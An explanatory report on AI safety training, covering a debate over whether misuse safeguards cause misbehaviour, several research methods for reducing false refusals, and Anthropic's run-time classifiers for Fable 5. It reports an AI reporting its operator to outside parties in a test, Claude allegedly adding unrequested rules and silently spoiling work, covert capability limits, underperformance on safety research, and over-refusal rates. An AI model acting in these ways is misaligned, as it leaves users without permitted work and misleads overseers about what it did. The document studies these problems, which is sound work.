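5. The safeguards do too little good to justify the risk, because sophisticated attackers get around them anyway, and removing them would help companies defend themselves.

There is good evidence that safeguards affect behaviour they don't target. For example, models refused legitimate requests from the students defending computer networks. But users can see a refusal and go elsewhere. Campos claims that the same training makes models deceive or obstruct people, that resistance to attack requires something like paranoia, and that safeguards caused the incident. His post does not test any of these claims.

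Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can have broad effects, which makes the argument more plausible, but it does not show that refusal training would have this particular effect. Someone who declines to help build a weapon is most likely careful, so the character account would predict that refusal training makes a model more cautious elsewhere. It might also predict that the model becomes more suspicious of users, if many users in the training data turn out to be attackers.

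Wang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that removing safeguards would improve a model's behaviour. They repeated their experiments on "helpful-only" models, which OpenAI had trained without refusals or other safety data. These models became about as misaligned as the safety-trained ones after supervised fine-tuning on bad advice, and substantially more misaligned after reinforcement learning. Even before this training, the helpful-only GPT-4o gave misaligned answers on 7% of the test, partly because it suggested suicide to vulnerable users. The results are not conclusive, because Wang and colleagues did not compare behaviour near forbidden subjects with behaviour elsewhere, and because current models resist attack much more strongly.

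Models had acted against their operators before. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* describes a test from May 2025 in which Anthropic placed the model in a fictional drug company. When the model found evidence that the company, its operator, had manipulated clinical trials, it reported the company to regulators and a newsroom without being told to. The test did not show whether misuse safeguards, broader ethical training or something else led the model to act.

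### Complaints about Claude

A few days after Campos's post, other users accused Claude of working against them. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports the case of Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating service Keeper AI. He said Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' preferences about skin tone and had deliberately spoiled a model for estimating IQ. In the exchange he published, Claude appears to agree to a policy on race, then removes it without telling anyone.

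Anthropic's spokesperson, Edwin Arbus, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it makes for itself during long tasks. His explanation could also apply to the earlier incident, although he was answering these complaints and not Campos. According to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, Arbus said that overcaution was not limited to machine-learning research and that Anthropic had seen it in its internal work. If overcaution is equally common on ordinary subjects, closeness to a forbidden subject cannot be its main cause. Anthropic did not publish rates that would show whether it is.

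Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that made it less effective at some AI research without telling the user. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew the safeguards after two days and promised visible notices instead. Anthropic also told users that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training. A user who gets poor work from Claude may therefore be seeing a deliberate limit, a self-imposed rule or an ordinary mistake.

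Asking the model which of these occurred helps little. Soha reports that Drew Breunig, founder of the company Cmpnd, told critics that chatbots nearly always apologise when challenged, even if they made the right choice. Independent tests would be better evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #194* a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, which suggests that a model's effort can depend on the subject. But safety research is not a forbidden subject, so this does not test whether misuse safeguards are responsible.

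### The experiments that Campos proposes

Campos calls for experiments before developers make such a consequential change, and he proposes three:

- **Distance from the subject.** Researchers would write prompts ranging from close to cybersecurity to plainly unrelated, then measure how often a model acts against its user or seeks power. Campos predicts a steep rise near cybersecurity. Outside researchers could run this test.
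- **Attacks that used closed models.** OpenAI and Anthropic would each estimate what share of recent serious cyber incidents involved its own models, then double the figure to approximate the share for all closed models. If the result exceeded 50%, Campos would remove the cyber safeguards trained into the models.
- **Trained safeguards and filters.** Developers would compare models with weaker and stronger trained safeguards, each combined with content filters ranging from none to very strict.

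The distance test could show that models behave worse on prompts close to cybersecurity, but not why. Web text about hacking contains plenty of deception and crime, so a model might behave worse on this subject even without safeguards. To find out whether safeguards contribute, researchers would need to run the same prompts on a matched model without safeguards. The comparison of safeguards and filters could provide that model.

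That comparison would also test whether filters alone can make a model paranoid, because a triggered filter ends the agent's run. Campos believes they can, but says he holds this belief only weakly. A filter outside the model does not change its weights. It could affect the model's behaviour only if the model was exposed to the filter during training or to text about it, so the experiment should control both kinds of exposure.

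The count of attacks is the least useful of the three for deciding whether to remove safeguards. Doubling one company's figure assumes that the two companies' models contribute equally. More importantly, the count includes attacks that succeeded despite the safeguards but leaves out those the safeguards prevented. Suppose closed models assisted 60 of 100 serious attacks, and their safeguards stopped another 200. The 60% share would pass Campos's threshold, yet removing the safeguards could triple the number of attacks. A developer would need to estimate how many more attacks would follow and how many of them better defences would stop.

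Campos's best guess is that developers should remove most cyber safeguards, including filters that end an agent's run, while helping companies strengthen their defences. For biology, he would keep the external classifiers and remove only the safeguards trained into the model.

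## Training methods that keep a constraint narrow

Instead of removing a safeguard that spreads to harmless requests, developers can change how they train it so that the model refuses what the policy forbids and little else. A fair test of such a method counts both the harmful requests the model still refuses and the harmless ones it refuses by mistake.

Researchers have tried changing the training examples, how training scores an answer, and how it updates the weights. Apart from OpenAI's work, nearly all the results below come from open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

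### Adding harmless look-alikes

A model may refuse the Python question because its training data held too few harmless prompts with the word "kill", but adding prompts of this kind doesn't always help. Lu and colleagues added the 250 harmless questions from XSTest to their mixture of 20,000 ordinary questions and 1,000 refusals. Qwen2.5-7B then refused fewer of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, but Llama-3-8B refused as many as before.

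They attribute this to the strong coupling between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes. If a training step raises the log-odds of refusing a question about killing a neighbour by 1, and the coupling with the Python question is 0.6, the same step raises the log-odds of refusing the Python question by about 0.6. Extra examples counteract this increase but don't remove the coupling.

Their own method, contrastive refinement, weakens the coupling before the model sees any refusals:

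1. The researchers collect the 250 harmless XSTest questions and 500 harmful prompts. They need no answers at this stage.
2. They run the prompts through a base model and compare the activations at a middle layer.
3. They adjust the weights up to that layer so that prompts from the same group become more alike and prompts from different groups less alike. The pairs that are hardest to separate get the largest adjustments. The later layers stay frozen.
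4. They then fine-tune the model on the original 21,000 examples.

The table compares the resulting models with ones that skipped the first three steps. OKTest is another set of harmless prompts with alarming words.

| Model and training | XSTest harmless refused | OR-Bench harmless refused | OKTest harmless refused | Safe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, standard | 27% | 28% | 25% | 72% |
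| With look-alikes added | 25% | 31% | 24% | 77% |
| With contrastive refinement | 2% | 17% | 14% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 34% | 66% | 13% | 95% |
| With look-alikes added | 26% | 47% | 15% | 95% |
| With contrastive refinement | 7% | 29% | 6% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, standard | 21% | 41% | 11% | 93% |
| With look-alikes added | 16% | 41% | 13% | 91% |
| With contrastive refinement | 7% | 15% | 8% | 91% |

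The XSTest results overstate how well the method works, because the same 250 test questions were used in training. On OKTest, which was not used in training, false refusals fell by only 3 to 11 percentage points. The OR-Bench results are more persuasive, since those prompts were also new to the models and the two bigger models improved by a large amount.

Contrastive refinement also reduced general performance. Llama's score on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 45% to 39%. When GPT-4o-mini compared the two larger models' answers to general prompts with those of their standard versions, it chose the refined model's answer about 46% of the time. Lu and colleagues note that the method does not explicitly protect stored knowledge. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miss refusals worded in unusual ways.

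### Teaching reasons without the refusal phrase

Most safety examples begin with a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then explain why. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether the stock sentence itself causes false refusals. They took 256 examples from the dataset Bianchi and colleagues used. They used Llama-3.3-70B to rewrite each answer as one refusal sentence followed by at least two sentences of reasons, and then to produce versions missing one of the two parts. They added 1,024 ordinary instructions to each version of the dataset and fine-tuned a separate copy of the base model on it.

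A model trained only on reasons still withholds dangerous help. When asked how to blow up a house, Llama-3.1-8B trained this way replied that this was illegal and could kill people, and gave no instructions. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it explained how. The copy trained with the refusal sentence apologised in both cases.

The base models had no safety training, so the useful comparison is between versions. In the table, a harmless request counts as refused if the model gave only a partial or overcautious answer.

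| Training answers | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench / MaliciousInstruct) | XSTest harmless refused | OKTest harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal sentence and reasons | 2% / 2% | 61% | 59% |
| Refusal sentence only | 3% / 2% | 52% | 56% |
| Reasons only | 2% / 6% | 29% | 40% |
| Reasons that name the request | 4% / 5% | 20% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B, refusal sentence and reasons | 1% / 0% | 51% | 45% |
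| Refusal sentence only | 5% / 1% | 44% | 47% |
| Reasons only | 4% / 6% | 25% | 23% |
| Reasons that name the request | 6% / 8% | 17% | 15% |

The fourth version of each model was trained on specific reasons, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", rather than generic ones that refer to "this kind of behavior". It made the fewest false refusals, probably because a specific reason ties the refusal to an act rather than to a word in the prompt. It also answered more harmful requests, up to 8% for Mistral. Kim and Kim describe the losses in safety as rare, but a developer would want to know which harmful requests the model answered.

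The refusal sentence seems to make the model refuse harmless questions partly because it is always the same. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every set of reasons, Llama refused 56% of XSTest's harmless questions, almost as many as with an apology. Replacing the single refusal sentence with 15 different ones lowered the rate from 61% to 45%. The model can easily learn to associate any fixed opening with surface features of the prompt.

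To test whether the sentence attaches to particular words, they kept it only in answers to prompts containing one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", Llama answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, down from 88%. The evidence for other words is weaker. When the word was "money", Llama answered 36% of harmless money questions, down from 60%, but that share also fell to 42% when any of the other words was chosen. Each word had only 50 test questions, so the drop for "kill", from 82% to 76%, amounts to three questions.

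Llama-3.3-70B both prepared the data and graded the main results. Its grades agreed closely with those of human reviewers (a kappa of 0.81), and grading with GPT-5.1 showed the same overall trend on safety. Average ability hardly changed, although with reasons alone rather than the full answers, Llama scored about 6 points lower on MMLU and Mistral scored 4 points higher.

### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

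A model trained either to refuse or to answer in full has to classify each request as acceptable or not, and it often can't do so when the question is dual-use, such as how a nerve toxin works. OpenAI's safe-completions method, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, scores the model's answer instead of judging the user's intent. It penalizes answers that violate the safety policy, more heavily for more serious violations. It rewards all other answers for helpfulness, whether they do what the user asked or explain what the model can't provide and offer a safe alternative.

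A simple way to write a reward with this structure is as a product:

**reward = helpfulness × safety**

Both scores run from 0 to 1, so a severe violation cancels any amount of helpfulness. The scores below, for the question about the toxin, are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains everything, including production | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains the mechanism, with some production details | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
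| Explains the mechanism and treatment only | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Refuses without explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The third answer scores 0.6 higher than the bare refusal. With β at 0.1, the formula for KL-penalised training multiplies the odds of that answer over the refusal by exp(6), or about 400. A yes-or-no standard that classed the question as harmful would instead give the refusal full marks and the third answer none.

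OpenAI reported that this training made its models safer, especially on dual-use requests, and considerably more helpful than training on refusals. When the models did break the policy, the violations were less severe. This fits the reward, which favours general information over operational detail regardless of who is asking. But OpenAI tested its own models against its own policy, and the method depends on the grader correctly identifying dangerous details. A refusal reveals nothing, but if the grader scores a hazardous explanation as safe, training will make the model more likely to give that explanation.

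### Reasoning from the written policy

A reasoning model can consult the policy before it answers. OpenAI published a way of training models to do this, deliberative alignment, in December 2024 and used it for its o-series. The training has four steps:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant part of the safety policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A second model that can also read the policy scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
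3. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. The model therefore has to learn the policy's content, because it will not see the text in use.
4. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward model that checks answers against the policy.

The trained model recalls the rules, reasons about how they apply and then answers. For the Python question, it could recall that the policy forbids helping to hurt people and note that a process is not a person. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted attacks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. The two models differed in many ways besides this training, so the comparison alone cannot show how much of the improvement came from it.

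Pattison and colleagues found that reasoning about a rule does not guarantee that the answer follows from it. Deliberative alignment trains the reasoning and the answer together to address this problem.

### Removing the harmful part of an update

Developers can also keep the same examples and objective but restrict how training changes the weights. At each step, the training program computes a gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. It then moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. A step that lowers the safety loss may raise the loss on general tasks, which is one source of the alignment tax.

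Sun and colleagues remove the component of each safety step that affects general ability. If **g** is the safety gradient and **u** is a direction of length 1 along the gradient of the general loss, the corrected gradient is:

**g′ = g − (g · u) u**

Suppose a model has only two weights. The general loss has the gradient (3, 4), so **u** is (0.6, 0.8). The safety loss has the gradient (5, −5), and the step size is 0.01.

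1. An ordinary safety step moves the weights by (−0.05, 0.05). The safety loss falls by about 0.50, but the general loss rises by 3 × (−0.05) + 4 × 0.05 = 0.05.
2. The overlap **g · u** is 5 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.8 = −1.
3. Subtracting −1 times **u** gives the corrected gradient (5.6, −4.2).
4. The corrected step moves the weights by (−0.056, 0.042). The general loss changes by 3 × (−0.056) + 4 × 0.042 = 0, while the safety loss still falls by 0.49.

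Removing the overlap reduces the safety improvement by 2% and avoids the damage, at least for a small step. The reduction depends on the overlap, and if the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, nothing would remain of the safety step. The formula also removes the overlap when it is positive, even though the original step would have improved both objectives.

Sun and colleagues used two general directions, one from up to 200 examples of helpful answers and one from up to 200 examples about truthfulness. They recomputed the directions every few steps because the gradients change as the weights change. They compared ordinary DPO with DPO that used the corrected steps. Higher scores on StrongREJECT mean more resistance to harmful requests.

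| Model | StrongREJECT | IFEval (instructions) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, original | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| After ordinary DPO | 97.7 | 41.2 | 66.2 |
| After DPO with projection | 85.9 | 63.8 | 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, original | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| After ordinary DPO | 63.6 | 63.2 | 73.4 |
| After DPO with projection | 72.6 | 63.4 | 72.8 |

With projection, Llama kept nearly all of its general ability but lost 12 of the 41 points that ordinary DPO had added on StrongREJECT. Qwen's resistance rose by 9 points with little change in its other scores. This is evidence against the explanation that projection merely weakened the training, which would fit Llama's results alone.

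The method protects only what the chosen examples measure. Qwen scored 3.3 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, before safety training and 1.9 after training with the helpfulness direction alone. The truthfulness direction brought the score back to 3.2. Projection also lengthened an SFT run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, although a run with 10,000 general examples mixed in took over 4 hours.

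Sun and colleagues designed projection to reduce the alignment tax. Their main comparison includes XSTest only as one of its safety scores, so it doesn't show how the false refusal rate changed. A model could keep its knowledge and its ability to follow instructions but still refuse a request to kill a Python process, unless the developer added a direction for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

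### Correcting the tokens where the decision is made

SFT on a long refusal trains the model on every token, although the first few usually determine whether it helps or refuses. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, looked for where a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, needed correcting by comparing its predictions on 500 harmful prompts with those of a copy instructed to be safe. The predictions differed most in the first 10 tokens of the reply and much less after the 30th. The gap was especially large at words such as "Sure" and "Here", which tend to open a compliant answer.

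Their method trains a model on its own answers, with a copy of itself as the teacher:

1. A frozen copy of the model becomes the teacher. For harmful prompts, it receives an extra instruction that encourages refusal. For harmless prompts, it receives one that encourages help.
2. The model in training, called the student, answers the prompt without the instruction.
3. At every token of that answer, the training program compares the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's and moves the student towards the teacher.

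In its basic form, the loss for one answer is a sum over its tokens:

**loss = Σ KL(teacher's probabilities, student's probabilities)**

Where the student's and teacher's predictions already agree, the loss term is close to zero and the weights hardly move. Most of the weight change therefore comes from the few tokens where the instruction changes the teacher's prediction. The researchers chose the refusal instruction by testing 30 candidates on the untrained model and picking the one that turned the largest share of unsafe answers into safe ones.

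The comparison is with ThinkSafe, an earlier method in which a model also writes its own safe answers but then learns them through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The figures for harmful answers are averages over three tests, and those for false refusals are averages over two.

| Model | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, ThinkSafe | Harmful answers, self-distilled | False refusals, ThinkSafe | False refusals, self-distilled |
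|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% | 19.0% | 15.4% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% | 13.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3% | 42.0% | 32.3% | 13.9% | 6.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8% | 10.0% | 8.8% | 8.0% | 4.1% |

Self-distillation mostly prevented the loss of reasoning ability. Across the five models, the average score on mathematics, science and code was 68.3% before safety training, 64.8% after ThinkSafe and 67.9% after self-distillation.

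The method was less successful at keeping refusals narrow. Fu and colleagues report fewer false refusals than with ThinkSafe on average, but the five original models had each refused fewer than 2% of harmless prompts, and all five refused more after training. The worst case was Qwen3-1.7B, which refused 20.8% of the harmless prompts in one test. Concentrating an update on the first tokens limits the damage to reasoning but does not by itself teach the model which prompts to refuse.

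Part of the advantage over ThinkSafe may come from searching for a good instruction, since models ended up safer when their teachers had a more effective instruction. The automatic grader Llama Guard judged all of the harmful answers, and a second grader, WildGuard, judged the refusals.

### Moving activations by just enough

*Just Enough Shifts* (Dabas, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents ACTOR, a method that starts from a model that already refuses too much and works on its refusal direction. Subtracting a fixed amount of this direction from every harmless prompt's activation is crude, because some prompts need a larger shift than others. When the researchers trained models towards a fixed shift, the models began to produce nonsense.

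They then measured the smallest shift that turned each false refusal into an answer. Prompts whose activations extended further along the refusal direction generally needed a larger one. The correlation was 0.63, so the relationship is real but accounts for only about 40% of the variation. ACTOR uses it as a shortcut:

1. The researchers find the refusal direction from 64 harmful and 64 harmless prompts, at the layer that best separates the two.
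2. For each training prompt, they measure how far its activation extends along that direction.
3. They set a target in proportion to this distance. Harmless prompts get a target further back along the direction, and harmful prompts get one further forward.
4. They train a single layer to produce activations closer to the targets, and recompute the refusal direction as the model changes.

If the proportion is one half, a harmless prompt that extends 4 units along the direction gets a target of 2, and one that extends 1 unit gets a target of 0.5. A harmful prompt that extends 6 units gets a target of 9. This training does not require the model to imitate written answers. It took 4 minutes for Llama-2-7B, compared with 15 minutes for SFT.

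The training set contained 100 prompts that models tend to refuse wrongly, 25 from each of four benchmarks, along with plainly harmless and harmful ones. The table shows the average false refusal rate over five tests and, separately, the rate on OKTest, the only test that supplied no training prompts.

| Model | False refusals, five tests | False refusals, OKTest | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
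| Llama-2-7B chat | 38.5% → 9.3% | 24.0% → 6.3% | 99.6% → 99.0% |
| Llama-2-13B chat | 39.5% → 15.9% | 21.3% → 9.3% | 100% → 99.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 28.2% → 23.0% | 26.0% → 22.0% | 94.0% → 92.5% |

The improvement in the Llama models carried over to OKTest, so they had learned more than the style of the training prompts. Gemma improved far less. Dabas and colleagues tried as few as 10 wrongly refused prompts, and report that ACTOR outperformed ordinary SFT with only 25. So few prompts could plausibly be enough if the models could already tell harmless prompts from harmful ones and needed only a small change in how that distinction affected refusal.

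In Llama-2-7B, training layer 13 produced the result above, while training layer 5 or 25 changed almost nothing.

These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the Llama 2 models had a lot of room for improvement because they were unusually prone to false refusals. GPT-4o graded every answer. The benchmarks also use different standards for what is harmless. Dabas and colleagues note that OR-Bench's harder set includes a request for illicit trading techniques. A model adjusted using such labels will answer whatever the benchmark's creators considered acceptable.

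### Editing only the weights behind refusal

A developer may instead want to add a refusal, for example of requests for legal advice, without making the model more cautious about everything else. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, try to do this by changing less than 5% of a model's weights. They worked on five categories (crime, hate, health, legal and sexual) in six Llama and Gemma models:

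1. They run the model on harmful prompts from one category, followed either by the opening of a refusal or by the opening of a compliant answer.
2. They swap parts of the network's activity between the two runs and score each output channel of the MLP blocks by how much it affects the next token. The top 15% to 20% of channels form the "circuit".
3. They fine-tune two copies of the model, one towards refusal and one towards compliance, and let only the circuit's weights change.
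4. They subtract the second copy's weights from the first's, multiply the difference by a chosen strength, and add it to the original model.

The method produces an ordinary model that runs without extra software. For requests about crime, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 42.2% to 83.6% on harmful prompts and only from 1.2% to 2.6% on harmless ones. When the researchers let all the MLP output weights change, the model refused a similar share of harmful prompts (86.0%) but also refused 15.4% of harmless ones.

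That is the most favourable case. The next table shows averages across all five categories for the two models studied most closely. Its last row is a control in which only the lowest-scoring channels could change.

| Weights changed | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful refused | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless refused | Gemma-3-4B, harmful refused | Gemma-3-4B, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25.8% | 1.2% | 22.6% | 0.4% |
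| All MLP output weights | 65.0% | 8.3% | 65.9% | 5.2% |
| Circuit only | 65.0% | 5.6% | 69.0% | 5.6% |
| Lowest-scoring channels | 44.7% | 1.3% | 65.4% | 8.2% |

In Llama, restricting the edit to the circuit reduced false refusals by about a third without reducing refusals of harmful requests. In Gemma, the choice of weights mattered much less, and editing even the channels that should have been irrelevant produced nearly as many refusals of harmful requests. In Llama, editing those channels (the last row) caused fewer refusals of both kinds, but this result is hard to interpret because the researchers used the edit strength that suited the circuit, and a stronger edit might have narrowed the gap.

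The edit also increased refusals outside its category. On another set of harmful prompts, the Llama model edited to refuse requests about crime refused 100% of those in a group of legal topics, up from 65%, and 90% of those about health, up from 50%. Kasliwal and colleagues found that the circuits for different categories overlap heavily, and they present this transfer as a benefit. It is a benefit if the developer wants all of those requests refused, but a drawback for a company that wants to block help with crime and still let its model discuss health.

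Knowledge and arithmetic scores stayed within a few points of the original. Instruction-following scores fell by up to 8.5 points, with the largest drop in the Llama model edited for sexual content. The researchers trained each edit only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. They also capped false refusals when choosing each edit's strength, generally at 10% but at 15% for health and legal topics, which helped keep those rates low. The edits did less in categories where the original models barely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Gemma-3-12B refused only 14.2% of harmful health requests after editing, because no choice of weights can make refusals selective if the model does not represent that distinction.

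## Classifiers and other limits applied at run time

Training a model to change one behaviour can affect others. A developer can avoid this by leaving the weights unchanged and limiting the model at run time, usually with a safety classifier that checks requests and answers. The developer can then revise the classifier without retraining the model, and can offer the same model to different customers with different limits.

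Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, have the same weights but different limits at run time. Anyone can use Fable 5, which runs behind broad classifiers, while only organisations that Anthropic has approved can use Mythos 5, which has fewer limits. Anthropic also trains the model to decline dangerous requests, so the classifiers add to safety fine-tuning. Classifiers work only while the developer controls access to the model, because anyone who downloads an open model can run it without them.

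### How a safety classifier works

Anthropic's classifiers are smaller AI systems trained to recognise particular kinds of request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company rebuilt the one for biology, and a help page, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, explains what happens when a user triggers one. The process has five steps:

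1. Staff write rules that separate what the classifier should flag from what it should let through. Anthropic calls these rules the classifier's constitution, but they are separate from Claude's Constitution.
2. They create training examples based on the rules and train the classifier on them.
3. They check that it flags harmful requests and lets harmless ones through, and decide how cautious it should be.
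4. In use, the classifier checks every request and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories. It also checks the model's output.
5. If the classifier flags something, Fable stops and a weaker model answers instead. The user sees a notice. Users can turn the switch off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

Choosing how cautious to be in step 3 means setting a threshold. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). It gives 0.05 to a question about mitochondria, 0.40 to one about how a snake toxin lowers blood pressure, and 0.95 to one about making a virus more infectious. A threshold of 0.5 blocks only the virus question, 0.3 also blocks the toxin question, and 0.03 blocks all three.

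A developer who has set the threshold at 0.03 can unblock the mitochondria question by raising the threshold to 0.1, but that would also let through any dangerous request that scored 0.08. Retraining the classifier to score the question at 0.01 would avoid this problem but take more work.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it believes are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". The margin makes the classifier less likely to miss a disguised harmful request. It also means that someone who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

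### A launch with almost all biology blocked

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It had previously offered models of this class only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, because the models were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its safeguards. These included classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Claude's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead of Fable 5.

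Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough, since well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research and its models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus used to deliver gene therapies. It outperformed specialised protein models without any explicit training for the task. A similar skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

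Anthropic therefore blocked almost all biology queries at first. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but refining the classifier before launch would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. It also argued that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

The effect on users was immediate. Mint reported Fable had refused the request "Tell me about mitochondria", a topic from school biology. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher at the Jackson Laboratory, found that it refused everything he typed, even "hello". He suspected the cause was his chat history, which included biology. This is plausible because, according to the help page, the classifiers also read saved memories.

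Anthropic said the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate could be much higher for a given profession. If biologists accounted for 3% of sessions and the classifiers interrupted all of those sessions, the overall rate could still be below 5%.

Unutmaz also objected to one company deciding which questions people may ask. A more accurate classifier would not address this objection, because the company would still write the rules.

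### Hidden limits on AI development

Fable 5 also launched with the limit on AI research mentioned earlier, which weakened the model's answers without the user's knowledge. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, traced the limit to a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, where Anthropic reports its safety tests. The limit applied to requests about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, and Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic argued that the limit avoided speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms.

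Critics included open-source researchers and some people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limit "appalling" and "anti-science". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

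Mint reported another objection, that hidden limits make a model harder to evaluate even if Anthropic's motives were good. A researcher who gets a poor result cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or a hidden limit is suppressing it.

When Anthropic reversed the policy, it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Its help page now lists a narrow set of AI-development tasks among the requests that trigger a visible switch to another model.

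### A stricter classifier for code

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

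The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says this classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic said the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work that several weaker models could also do. If so, the new classifier prevented very little additional harm while hindering programmers. It may still have been worthwhile if it helped end the suspension, but that is a different justification from preventing attacks.

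### Fewer blocks

Anthropic then began to narrow the classifiers. For biology, it rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In August, it reported that biology fallbacks, in which another model answers, had fallen by about 85%. The drop was largest for everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework.

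Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describe further reductions in two later releases. All figures in the table come from Anthropic's own tests or counts.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Reported change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Fable 5 before the update |
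| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session | Earlier safeguards on Fable 5 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks overall (cybersecurity 60%, biology 40%) | Fable 5.1 |

Blocks can fall for reasons other than a more accurate classifier. The September figure partly reflects a change of policy, because Anthropic began to let Fable look for software vulnerabilities, though not write programs that exploit them. Blocks would also fall if the threshold were raised or if people asked different things, for example because biologists had given up on Fable.

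Anthropic has also described the 85% figure in two ways, applying it to biology-related fallbacks in general in August and to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine in September. These quantities could be very different, because the classifier still blocks most professional research.

According to Help Net Security, Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. Outside testers, including government institutes in the United States and Britain, have tried to get past Fable's classifiers. No outsider appears to have measured how often the classifiers block harmless requests, or whether the share of harmful requests they miss changed as blocks became rarer. Anthropic also gives percentages without the underlying counts, so readers cannot tell what share of Fable's remaining blocks are mistakes. It could be most of them if harmful requests are rare.

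According to Fable 5.1's system card, Anthropic kept the classifiers' margin wide because the model's cyber skills had improved, and the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic says that, to disrupt coordinated attacks, it charges for certain requests that the biology, copying and AI-development classifiers block before the model has written anything, so some users pay for requests that were blocked by mistake. It says these categories have the fewest false positives.

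### Access for verified users

Even a better classifier that can tell a question about mitochondria from one about weapons cannot distinguish between two people who ask for the same thing. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. A vaccine researcher or an attacker could ask for help with that step, so the developer needs to know who is asking to tell them apart.

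Anthropic reported that in May 2025 it was already exempting some users from its classifiers on a small scale, after manually checking whether their organisation was legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure. When it launched Fable 5, it promised similar access for a small number of biologists.

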